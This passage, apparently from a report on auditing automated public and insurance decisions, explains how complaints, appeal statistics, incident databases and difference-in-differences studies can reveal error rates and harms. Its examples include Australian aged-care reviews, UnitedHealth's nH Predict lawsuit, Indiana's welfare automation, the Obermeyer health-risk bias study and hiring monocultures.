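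MiDAS was often right that a claimant's figures didn't match or that they had been overpaid, but the Michigan Talent Investment Agency treated this as proof of dishonesty. The agency explained that in most of the cases it reversed, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Martin's weekly figures differed from her employer's because she had divided her pay by two. A reviewer who asked whether she had meant to deceive anyone would have found this explanation, but one who checked only whether the figures matched would have upheld the finding against her.

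## Reading complaints, appeals and incident reports

An agency can redo a sample of its own decisions, but an ombudsman or a journalist usually starts without access to the agency's files. Their first evidence tends to come from people who believe a decision was wrong and say so in a complaint, an appeal or an interview. These accounts can prove that a fault exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because the people who speak up are few and not typical of everyone affected.

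### Who complains, and about what

Before someone appeals, they have to notice the decision, suspect that it is wrong, know that they can challenge it and have the energy to try. A person recovering from a stroke may not get past the first step. Those who do appeal have often lost more, suffered a more obvious mistake or have a relative who is good with forms, so their cases may be stronger than average. Their cases can also be weaker, because some people contest every refusal. Meanwhile, someone who gets a wrong but plausible letter, like the tenant's, never thinks to appeal.

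Appeal and success rates can vary a lot even within one programme. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that in traditional Medicare in 2022, about 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport led to an appeal, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For certain medical equipment, only 1.5% of refusals led to an appeal, but 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed about equipment, or perhaps Medicare made more mistakes about it, but the appeal figures can't show which.

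Many people also don't know that software decided their case. A letter may give an amount or a refusal and an official's name, so the recipient complains about the official. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the bill to restore the override in Australian aged care would also require each notice to explain how officials used the assessment tool. Until notices do this, an investigator who searches complaints for the word "algorithm" will miss most of the relevant ones. A better approach is to look for signs of a shared fault, such as identical wording in letters, the same odd amount or a cluster of decisions on one date.

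### The aged-care reviews

Australians made 989 requests for review of the aged-care tool's decisions between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The monthly rate rose tenfold, from about 14 to about 140. Liao describes the rise as nearly sixfold, but that figure compares a seven-month total with a twelve-month total.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests:

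| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Affirmed the original decision | 92 |
| Varied it or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

Officials changed 132 of the 224 decisions they either affirmed or changed, or 59%. They changed 22% of all 606 decisions. Both figures are correct, so a department and its critics could each cite the one that supports their case.

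The 59% is evidence that reviews often overturned the original result when they reached a decision. This is a good reason to examine the tool more closely, and it may encourage someone who is unsure whether to persist with a request. It doesn't mean that 59% of all classifications are wrong, because the people who asked for a review already thought theirs was wrong.

The 22% is the share of finalised requests that ended in a change. It is too low as an error rate for the tool because it counts the original decision as right whenever an applicant withdrew. Some applicants may have withdrawn because they realised the decision was fair, but others may have given up, died or received a new assessment. If all the requests that ended without a known ruling had concerned wrong decisions, the share would be 85%. The department could narrow this range cheaply by phoning a random 50 of the 215 people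 who withdrew, or their families, to ask why.

Even the 92 affirmed decisions need careful interpretation. Assessors can change what goes into the tool, but the algorithm still determines the funding. If the reviewing officials have to follow the same rules, they can correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility but must affirm a result that follows from correct answers, however badly it fits the person's needs. The reviews would then reveal mistakes in the inputs more reliably than mistakes in the algorithm.

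We can't work out the tool's error rate from these figures without knowing the number of assessments. For example, with invented totals, one in 20 people would have asked for a review if the tool had classified 20,000 in those seven months, but one in 200 if it had classified 200,000. The comparison with 2024–25 has the same problem, because a tenfold rise in requests would mean little if ten times as many people had received a decision they could challenge. Publicity may also have added to the rise.

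A cluster of similar cases can be more useful than any of these percentages. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Liao reports that the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of rapidly deteriorating cases. The government could act on this without an error rate because the cases shared a diagnosis and pointed to a specific weakness in how the tool ranked people.

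### What appeals say about everyone else

Simple arithmetic shows how little appeals reveal about the people who don't make them. Suppose that an insurer refuses 100,000 requests for treatment. Patients appeal 1% of the refusals, or 1,000, and win 80% of the appeals, or 800. If the appeal results are right, 800 refusals were wrong and 200 were correct, and nobody has checked the other 99,000. They might all be correct or all be wrong:

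lowest possible error rate = 800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8%

highest possible error rate = (800 + 99,000) ÷ 100,000 = 99.8%

The insurer could truthfully say that fewer than 1% of its refusals had proved wrong, even though, as a campaigner could point out, it loses four out of five appeals.

More appeals of the same kind would barely help, but a small repeat-decision sample would. Suppose that trained people redo 400 of the unappealed cases, chosen at random, and find that 24 of the refusals, or 6%, were wrong:

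wrong refusals = 800 + (99,000 × 6%) = 6,740

The estimated error rate is about 6.7%, with a margin of about 2.3 percentage points. By that estimate, about 5,900 people were wrongly refused and never appealed, more than seven for each person who won an appeal. Reviewing the sample takes about 270 hours at 20 minutes a case for each of two reviewers, or seven weeks' work for one person.

#### Medicare Advantage

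The range is almost as wide in real data. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, had 33 million members in 2024. According to KFF, their insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions that year and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or roughly 380,000. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the refusals that weren't appealed were correct, to 97.8%, if none of them were.

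Even the lower figure may overstate insurers' mistakes. As in the WISeR pilot, some reversals may only mean that a doctor had since supplied a missing document, a possibility that KFF raises. An auditor who redoes a sample of refusals should therefore check both whether the insurer decided correctly on the documents it had and whether the patient actually qualified. If the answer to both is often yes, the main problem is paperwork. A random sample of 400 unappealed refusals would narrow the range from 88 percentage points to less than nine, whatever the auditor found.

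The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If only people with the strongest cases had been appealing in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped, but it stayed above 80% in every year. This suggests that many of the refusals nobody contested would also have been overturned on appeal. It is weaker evidence about the 88% that still went unappealed in 2024, some of which may be hopeless cases. Sayce made a similar check on Carer's Allowance alerts.

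Comparing insurers by refusal rate can also mislead. UnitedHealth Group had the highest rate, 12.8%, and Elevance the lowest, 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so each refused roughly 13 requests for every 100 members. Elevance's rate may be lower because it requires permission for more of the routine treatment that insurers nearly always approve. Centene, which had many requests and a high refusal rate, refused about 36 per 100 members.

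A high success rate on appeal also doesn't prove that an insurer makes worse decisions. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed and Kaiser 51.0%, but insurers decide these first appeals themselves, so one that rarely admits mistakes will have a low rate even if it makes many. The figures also cover all prior authorisation decisions, whether a person or software made them, and don't separate nursing care from scans. CMS is testing more detailed reporting by plan and service in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

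#### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known claim about an automated system's error rate in US health insurance is based on appeals. In November 2023 the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the tool to override patients' doctors, knowing that the tool had a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

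Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains where the 90% comes from. It is the share of challenged refusals that ended in a reversal. Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry, so this is not a point made to protect the company. Putting the alleged figures through the same arithmetic gives the widest range of all:

| | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Possible error rate |
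|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insurer | 1% | 80% | 0.8% to 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |

The last row uses 0.2% as a share of refusals, although the complaint gives it as a share of policyholders. It is also far below the 11.5% in the annual data, so an investigator would need to know what each figure measures before relying on it.

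Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care, until Lokken died. Potter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that description is accurate, staff had a strong reason to follow the estimate, whatever formal power they had to depart from it.

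UnitedHealth Group, in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), replies that nH Predict helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge and does not decide coverage. Its care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. Only its doctors, of whom there are about 122, can refuse care, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The company also says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care, but set the final date themselves.

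That last detail means the tool could affect coverage even if the rest of the company's account is true. A review can lead a coordinator to refer the case to a doctor, who may end the coverage. If the tool predicts 17 days for a patient who will need 30, an early review gives the insurer a chance to stop paying sooner than it could after a review on day 28. A comparison of the predicted dates, review dates and coverage end dates in the company's records could show how often this happens.

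The court may never rule on how often the refusals were wrong. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survive, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review they had paid for. A company could win or lose on that argument whether or not most of its refusals were medically correct.

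The case has already brought out evidence that appeals could not. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on the tool's design goals, its expected savings, its internal oversight, and the evaluation and discipline of staff who make recommendations about this kind of care. The documents go back to 2017, before the company used the tool, so they give the plaintiffs a rough baseline. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict, in 2019. This increase is a serious warning sign, but it's unclear how much the tool contributed, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

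The court put off the central question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. In May, the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company add a defence, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable, so the certification and trial dates may slip.

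### How one complaint can expose a fault

One complaint can show how a system goes wrong, even though it can't establish an error rate. In the visa case in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, for example, the fault was in a single line of a database.

A man the Ombudsman calls Mr D applied for protection in Australia. The Department of Home Affairs refused, and he appealed. The tribunal split his family's case between two divisions. The first division found in his favour and sent his application back to the department to reconsider. Three months later, the second ruled that it had no jurisdiction over him because the first had already dealt with his case.

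The department recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but not why. Its software therefore processed Mr D's case as if he had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay in the country while he waited. His employer suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which contained everything it needed to see the mistake, but the department told him to apply for a new visa. It rejected his first application on the false ground that he had no live protection claim, and his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, the department said that it could not review a decision once made, and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter. It granted his third application. The Ombudsman found the cancellation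 unlawful, and the department agreed to apologise, tell him how to claim compensation, and review the two-month delay and how it records tribunal outcomes.

The same fault could have affected anyone whose case went to two divisions, not just Mr D. The department can use his complaint to look for these people by finding every visa that the software cancelled after an entry of "no jurisdiction" and reading the tribunal's reasons. Better data entry will protect future applicants, but only a search like this will find people who already lost a visa and didn't have a lawyer.

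An investigator can reconstruct the decision behind any well-documented complaint step by step, find where a correct fact led to a wrong result, and then check who else's case went through that step. Complaints that staff have closed as repeats are a good place to start. Someone who writes five times about the same decision may be unreasonable, but they may also be the only person with both the evidence and the stamina to prove that the automated decision is wrong.

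### What incident databases record

Several public databases collect cases of harm caused by AI. They are useful for learning how similar systems have failed elsewhere, but they are even less like a random sample than appeals are.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three incident databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. People select the cases in two of the databases, while the third, run by the OECD, groups news reports. The study counts each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, including any lawsuits that follow. The number of incidents therefore can't measure how much harm there was, since a scheme that sent unlawful debts to 400,000 people would count as one incident, just like a chatbot that told one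 student to die.

Slow harm can qualify as a continuing episode, but the databases depend on media coverage, and an underpayment of £9 a month rarely makes the news. If such a case is recorded at all, it will probably be because of a court ruling or an official report years after the harm began. Even among recorded incidents, the date the harm began is often unknown. It was missing for 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied in detail, so they had to use the date in the database. For nearly half of these incidents, therefore, the records can't be used to work out how long the fault went undetected.

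Those 1,901 incidents involved companies that must warn investors about important risks in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 950 cases, or half, the company disclosed no risk of that type in its filings before or after the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, fewer than 2%.

Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers' explanation is that companies disclose what could cost them money, as the law requires. Companies that used someone else's system had warned of the type of risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied the system. This matters for automated decisions because lenders and employers often buy their software, and they may know more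 than the supplier about what happened to the people affected.

If anything, these results overstate disclosure, because the study counts a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate results, even if the filing never mentions the incident. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but hardly fell for harms to society. The study can't measure how often companies keep quiet about harm that no journalist has found, since each case had to reach a database first. It also leaves out 6,771 incidents that involved no company registered with the SEC. Benefits agencies don't file with the SEC, so an investigator looking into one will find no disclosures there.

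### How ombudsmen look for early warnings

An ombudsman hears complaints about many public bodies and can notice a pattern that no single complainant could see. In its *Ombudsman Review*, an update from 2 November 2026, the UK's Ethics and Integrity Commission asks whether ombudsmen should do more to investigate such patterns before they become scandals. The review follows a 2025 report in which the Committee on Standards in Public Life found that public bodies too often miss early signs of systemic failure. One scandal the Committee examined was Horizon, in which the Post Office blamed its branch managers for losses that its faulty accounting software had falsely recorded.

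An ombudsman who can act only on complaints, like an appeals process, can miss harm to people who don't come forward. In Northern Ireland and Wales, ombudsmen can open investigations on their own initiative. The Ethics and Integrity Commission reports evidence that this has helped uncover poor treatment of vulnerable people whose circumstances may stop them from complaining. It also cautions that big structural inquiries could draw staff away from individual cases, the source of many warnings. Its final report is due in February 2027.

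The commission notes that AI has contributed to a rise in cases reaching ombudsmen, which makes trends harder to read. If complaints about a housing agency rise by half in a year, the agency may have become worse, or its tenants may have found it easier to write a complaint. Comparing it with other agencies helps to show which explanation is more likely. If complaints about the others have also risen by half, there is little reason to single this one out, but if they have risen by only a tenth, it deserves a closer look.

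An ombudsman who can start investigations on their own initiative should also look where complaints are unusually rare. Suppose two benefit offices each decide 10,000 cases a month, and one gets 50 complaints while the other gets five. The second office may be excellent, or it may serve people who don't speak the language of the appeal form. Redoing 200 random cases from each office would help the ombudsman find out which.

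## Measuring the effect on people's lives

An ombudsman who redoes 200 cases can estimate how many decisions a benefit office got wrong, but not how those decisions affected people. To learn that, someone has to follow people's debts, health and housing for months or years, and compare them with those of people the system did not reach.

A correct decision can do more harm than a wrong one. Suppose a tenant's earnings pass the limit for the housing supplement, and the software correctly stops the payment two days before the rent is due. The agency has sent no warning, so the tenant misses the rent and takes out an expensive loan. Another tenant, who has savings, gets £50 too little in March and the missing £50 in April. Only the second case would count as an error in a repeat-decision sample.

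Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that measures of an algorithm's accuracy or fairness reveal little about how it affects people, and that researchers need social science methods to study those effects. Vendors of hiring software, for example, advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Even a tool that treats every group alike may demean applicants who have to perform for a machine to get a shop job. The argument is less convincing for benefits, where a wrong amount usually costs someone money. But even then, researchers can't calculate the harm from an error rate without finding out what happened to the people affected.

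### Finding a fair comparison

Counting bad outcomes after a decision is not enough to measure its effect, because people's lives were already changing. In *Disability and Distress*, Deshpande, Gross and Su studied bankruptcies, foreclosures, evictions and home sales among people who applied for US disability benefits. These events peak around the time of application and then become less common, whether or not people get the benefit. An agency that followed only the applicants it refused would see their troubles ease and might conclude that refusal was harmless.

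For a fair comparison, the researchers used a rule that makes it easier to qualify for the benefit above a certain age. They found that receiving it substantially reduced financial distress. Refused applicants recovered, but probably less than they would have with the money.

Automated systems often have sharp cut-offs that allow a similar comparison. Suppose that software stops a supplement when earnings reach £1,500 a month. Tenants who earn £1,490 are much like those who earn £1,510, except that they still get the money. If 12% of the first group and 17% of the second are behind with their rent a year later, losing the supplement probably explains the difference of five percentage points. (This works only for people near the limit, and it fails if they cut their hours to stay below it.)

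That comparison measures the effect of losing the supplement, whether a person or software made the decision. To measure the effect of the software, an investigator needs a comparison group still under the old system. Agencies often introduce software one region at a time, so the regions still waiting for it can serve as that group.

#### Difference-in-differences

The standard method, difference-in-differences, compares how much an outcome changed in the two groups:

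effect = (after − before, with the software) − (after − before, without it)

The table gives invented figures for the share of tenants behind with their rent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that got the software | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Offices still waiting for it | 8% | 11% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. Using only the first row would double the estimate, because it would include the rise in arrears that rents or fuel bills were causing everywhere. Comparing only the two "after" figures would also overstate the effect, at 5 points, because a gap existed before the software arrived.

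Each of the four percentages is based on 4,000 tenants, so the margin of error is about two points and the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 500 tenants each, the margin would be about 5.5 points, and the result would be weak evidence of an effect.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the software, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The groups can start at different levels. If a factory closed near the offices that got the software, arrears there would have risen faster anyway, and the estimated effect of the software would wrongly include that extra rise.

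Nobody can prove the assumption, because nobody can observe what would have happened in those offices without the software, but an investigator can test it. If the two groups were already drifting apart in earlier years, the comparison is a poor one. The investigator can also repeat the calculation for something the software should not affect, such as arrears among tenants who don't claim the supplement. The result should be close to zero. If a different comparison group gives a very different answer, at least one of the groups is unsuitable.

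### Indiana's welfare automation

In December 2006 the US state of Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for three programmes. SNAP helps people buy food, TANF pays cash to poor families with children, and Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before the contract, claimants dealt with a local caseworker who knew their case. Under it, they applied online or by phone and got a different operator each time they called. The state still made the final decision on eligibility.

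Call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered, and applicants could be refused over one missing document. The notices didn't explain what was wrong. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, a woman with terminal cancer missed an interview because she was in hospital, phoned to explain, and lost her benefits anyway. Someone who qualifies for food and medical care can lose both in this way even when the procedure is followed exactly.

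The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009, when 59 of its 92 counties had switched, and decided to end the contract that December. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared these 59 counties with 31 that never switched. They left out the two most populous counties, which were unlike any of the automated ones. Their data covered nearly 3 million benefit recipients and included tax records, so they could see who joined and left each programme and what those people had earned before the change.

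| Programme | Time between renewals | Enrolment one year after the switch | Six years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | 24% lower | no difference |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The losses were largest where people had to renew most often. TANF families are also poorer on average, so they might simply have found the new system harder to use. Wu and Meyer tested this by looking at people who had received all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5%, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing. These were the same people, so the difference must come mainly from the programmes. Each renewal was another chance to lose a benefit over a form. (Hospitals also have a financial reason to help their patients stay on Medicaid.)

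#### Testing the comparison

The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the others, but SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for about 18 years. The biggest threat to the comparison was the recession that began soon after the rollout. If it had hit the automated counties less hard, fewer people there would have needed help, but Wu and Meyer found that unemployment continued to follow similar trends in both groups after the switch. Leaving out 26 counties damaged by floods made little difference. Adding border counties in neighbouring states gave a similar result for SNAP, which is reassuring because the loss of state staff to IBM might have disrupted Indiana's other counties too.

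Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not run. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare hardly changed, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports disabled and elderly people on low incomes, fell by 2% to 3%. They suggest that caseworkers used to tell people about SSI. The counties may instead have been diverging slightly for other reasons, which could explain a good part of the 4% fall in Medicaid but not the 24% fall in TANF. The Medicaid result is also less certain because counties switched in groups. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, they could no longer rule out chance for Medicaid, but the short-term falls in SNAP and TANF held up reasonably well.

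#### Who lost benefits, and for how long

After the switch, the average past income of people receiving SNAP fell slightly in the automated counties relative to the others. Wu and Meyer looked separately at people joining and people leaving, and found that the average fell only because fewer better-off applicants were joining. Those who left had past incomes 7.9% lower than the comparison would predict, and were more likely to have a disability in the household. An official who saw only the average might have concluded that the system was directing help to those who needed it most.

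Some of the people kept out were probably not entitled to help. After 2008, the share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana relative to the national share, although Indiana's figure includes counties that never switched.

Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still about 2% lower. By then, the 3% gap in SNAP enrolment could have been due to chance. TANF enrolment had recovered completely, but Indiana limits adults to 24 months of TANF, so most of the families receiving it six years later were new recipients, not families who had lost it and got it back.

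#### What the comparison cannot separate

The software, the call centres, the demand to resubmit old documents and the loss of caseworkers all came at once, so difference-in-differences measures their combined effect. To isolate the software's effect, Indiana would have had to give some counties online forms and let them keep their caseworkers. The later recovery doesn't isolate it either, because the state again changed several things at once when it moved decisions back to local offices and restored more face-to-face help. Another state could use the study as a warning against removing caseworkers while automating, but not as an estimate of what online forms alone would do.

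### From lost benefits to debt and crime

Losing food assistance already harms someone who qualifies for it, but enrolment figures don't show whether that person then went hungry, fell into debt or found a better job. Wu's early account of the project, *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, listed health, solvency, homelessness and children's incomes in adulthood as outcomes to study next.

Rodrigues Silva Tabak (2023), in *Essays on applied microeconomics*, used the same rollout to study debt and crime. In the automated counties, more accounts went to debt collectors, the sums owed on them grew, bankruptcies rose and credit scores fell. Crime also rose, mainly property crime. The financial data came from a 1% sample of US consumers and the crime data from police reports to the FBI, according to a conference poster on the research, Tabak and Bhardwaj's *Welfare Programs, Eligibility Tightening, and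 Financial Distress*. The analysis allowed for changes in each county's income and employment.

These results are plausible but weaker evidence than the enrolment figures, because they compare whole counties, where most residents had never claimed a benefit. About 9% of people in the automated counties received SNAP before the switch, so a 15% fall amounts to roughly 1.4% of residents. Suppose, for illustration, that bankruptcies rose by 0.1 percentage points across a county. If the people who lost SNAP accounted for all of the increase, their own bankruptcy rate must have risen by about seven percentage points, which is a very large rise. Serious harm to a small group can therefore barely change a county average, and when the average does change noticeably, something else, such as the recession, may be partly responsible. Linking each person's benefit record to their credit file would give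 much stronger evidence.

Linked records also let researchers follow people long enough to detect slow harm. In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith matched benefit records to court and police data for young people who lost SSI at 18. They compared people who turned 18 before and after a 1996 law that made officials more likely to review eligibility at that age. Losing the benefit increased the number of criminal charges by 20% over the next two decades. Software did not make these decisions, but an agency that automates similar reviews and evaluates them only after a year cannot detect an effect like this.

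### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Researchers can follow people carefully and still miss the harm if they measure the wrong outcome. The classic example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019), which examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

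The software gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors were asked to consider others above the 55th percentile. The developer trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

Measured by cost, the scores were fair. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues also linked the scores to medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function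 at the same score.

Care for a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, because of barriers to care such as transport, work and mistrust of doctors. The software predicted cost accurately, so it underestimated the needs of people who had received too little care.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect to close this gap completely, because it would have to know in advance who would be ill. The researchers also trained new models, and the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with a model that predicted cost and 26.7% with one that predicted chronic conditions.

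Doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Picking the patients predicted to have the most health conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The study is strong evidence that the software passed over sicker people. It did not measure how much this worsened their health, which would depend on how well the extra care works.

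*Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the developer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. NYCLU, a New York civil liberties group, reports that the researchers removed 84% of the bias by combining past spending with other measures. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that in a later test of new methods on this case, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify which outcome would produce the least bias, so an auditor may not need millions of records to find a problem like this.

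Cost prediction is still common. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes how Medicare adjusts its payments to private insurers for the expected cost of each member's care. Predicting cost makes more sense there because the payments are meant to cover costs, but predicted costs will still be low for a group that has received too little care in the past.

### Harms that leave few records

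Debt is the easiest of the hidden harms to measure, but credit files cover only formal borrowing. They leave out money borrowed from family, skipped meals and often unpaid rent. Landlords' accounts and court records of evictions can supply some of the missing information.

Investigators usually have to measure stress with a survey. They learn more if they ask the same questions before and after decisions are automated, both in areas that make the switch and in areas still waiting for it. Asking people how they feel only after a scandal is of limited use, because nobody knows how they would have answered before it. The people in most distress may not reply, so investigators should check whether those who lost money responded less often than those who didn't.

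Illness is harder to measure, because someone who loses health insurance sees a doctor less often, so recorded diagnoses may fall while people's health gets worse. The same problem caused errors in the risk software, which was trained on data about the care people received. Emergency admissions are a better measure because people have less choice about them. Better still, the investigator could offer blood-pressure and blood-sugar tests to random samples of people from both areas.

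Checking decisions misses people who stop applying, because no decision is made about them. To include them, Wu and Meyer calculated the share of people not on a programme who joined it each month. The switch reduced this share by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points, or 30 to 50 fewer people a month for every 100,000 who were not enrolled. The figure combines people who never applied, people who gave up halfway and people whom the state refused. An agency can separate the last two groups by logging when each person starts a form, submits it and receives an answer. Those logs still miss people who never start a form, perhaps because a neighbour told them that applying is hopeless, so a survey has to include people who look eligible and have never claimed.

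### Deaths among affected people

Families described relatives who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices from Robodebt. Such accounts are a compelling reason to investigate, but a count of deaths can't show a system's overall effect, because some people in any large group would have died anyway.

Suppose an agency sends debt notices to 10,000 people and 60 of them die within a year, when 50 deaths would be expected among people of the same age and health. Chance alone could move the total by about 15 in either direction, so the notices might have caused ten deaths, or more, or none. If the agency had sent 100,000 notices and 600 people had died instead of the expected 500, the excess would be too large to dismiss as chance. The smaller study could easily miss a real effect, so an agency should not present its result as proof of safety.

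The expected number of deaths has to be based on similar people. People on sickness benefits die younger than the general population regardless of the letters they receive, so comparing them with the general population would exaggerate the letters' effect.

Timing can produce the opposite mistake, making the notices appear to protect people. Suppose the agency posts its notices over a year, and an analyst compares deaths among everyone who received one with deaths among everyone who didn't. A person who died in February can't receive a notice in June, so that death counts in the group without notices. The analyst should take everyone who was alive on 1 June, and compare deaths over the next six months between people whose notices were due that day and people whose notices were due in December. This comparison is fair as long as the agency did not choose the order by health or the size of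 the debt.

Even a clear excess of 100 deaths would not show which of the 600 people who died would otherwise have lived. For the family of one of them, the letters, phone records and coroner's findings may be better evidence than the comparison.

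## Adding up harm across many organisations

An investigator can follow everyone affected by one agency's software and still miss harm that builds up across organisations. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty screening tool can apply elsewhere. But if other employers use the same tool, they may all turn that person down, and no employer has records that would show this.

Suppose that 100,000 suitable people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. (The figures are invented.)

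| | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at each employer | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 89,300 | 20,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 20,000 |

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular suitable person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share a tool that gives them all the same result, the chance is one in five. An auditor who checked any one employer would report a 20% error rate in both cases.

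Most real markets fall somewhere in between. If nine employers share the tool and the tenth makes independent decisions, the share of suitable people whom all ten reject drops from 20% to 4%. That one employer gives 16,000 people a chance they would not otherwise have had.

Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop.

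### Evidence from one hiring vendor

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from a vendor called pymetrics. The records cover about 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. Employers typically rejected applicants who weren't recommended. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

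Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. The models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied for four positions and 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have got none. This comparison is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for each position's own rejection rate and still found more people with no recommendations than chance would produce.

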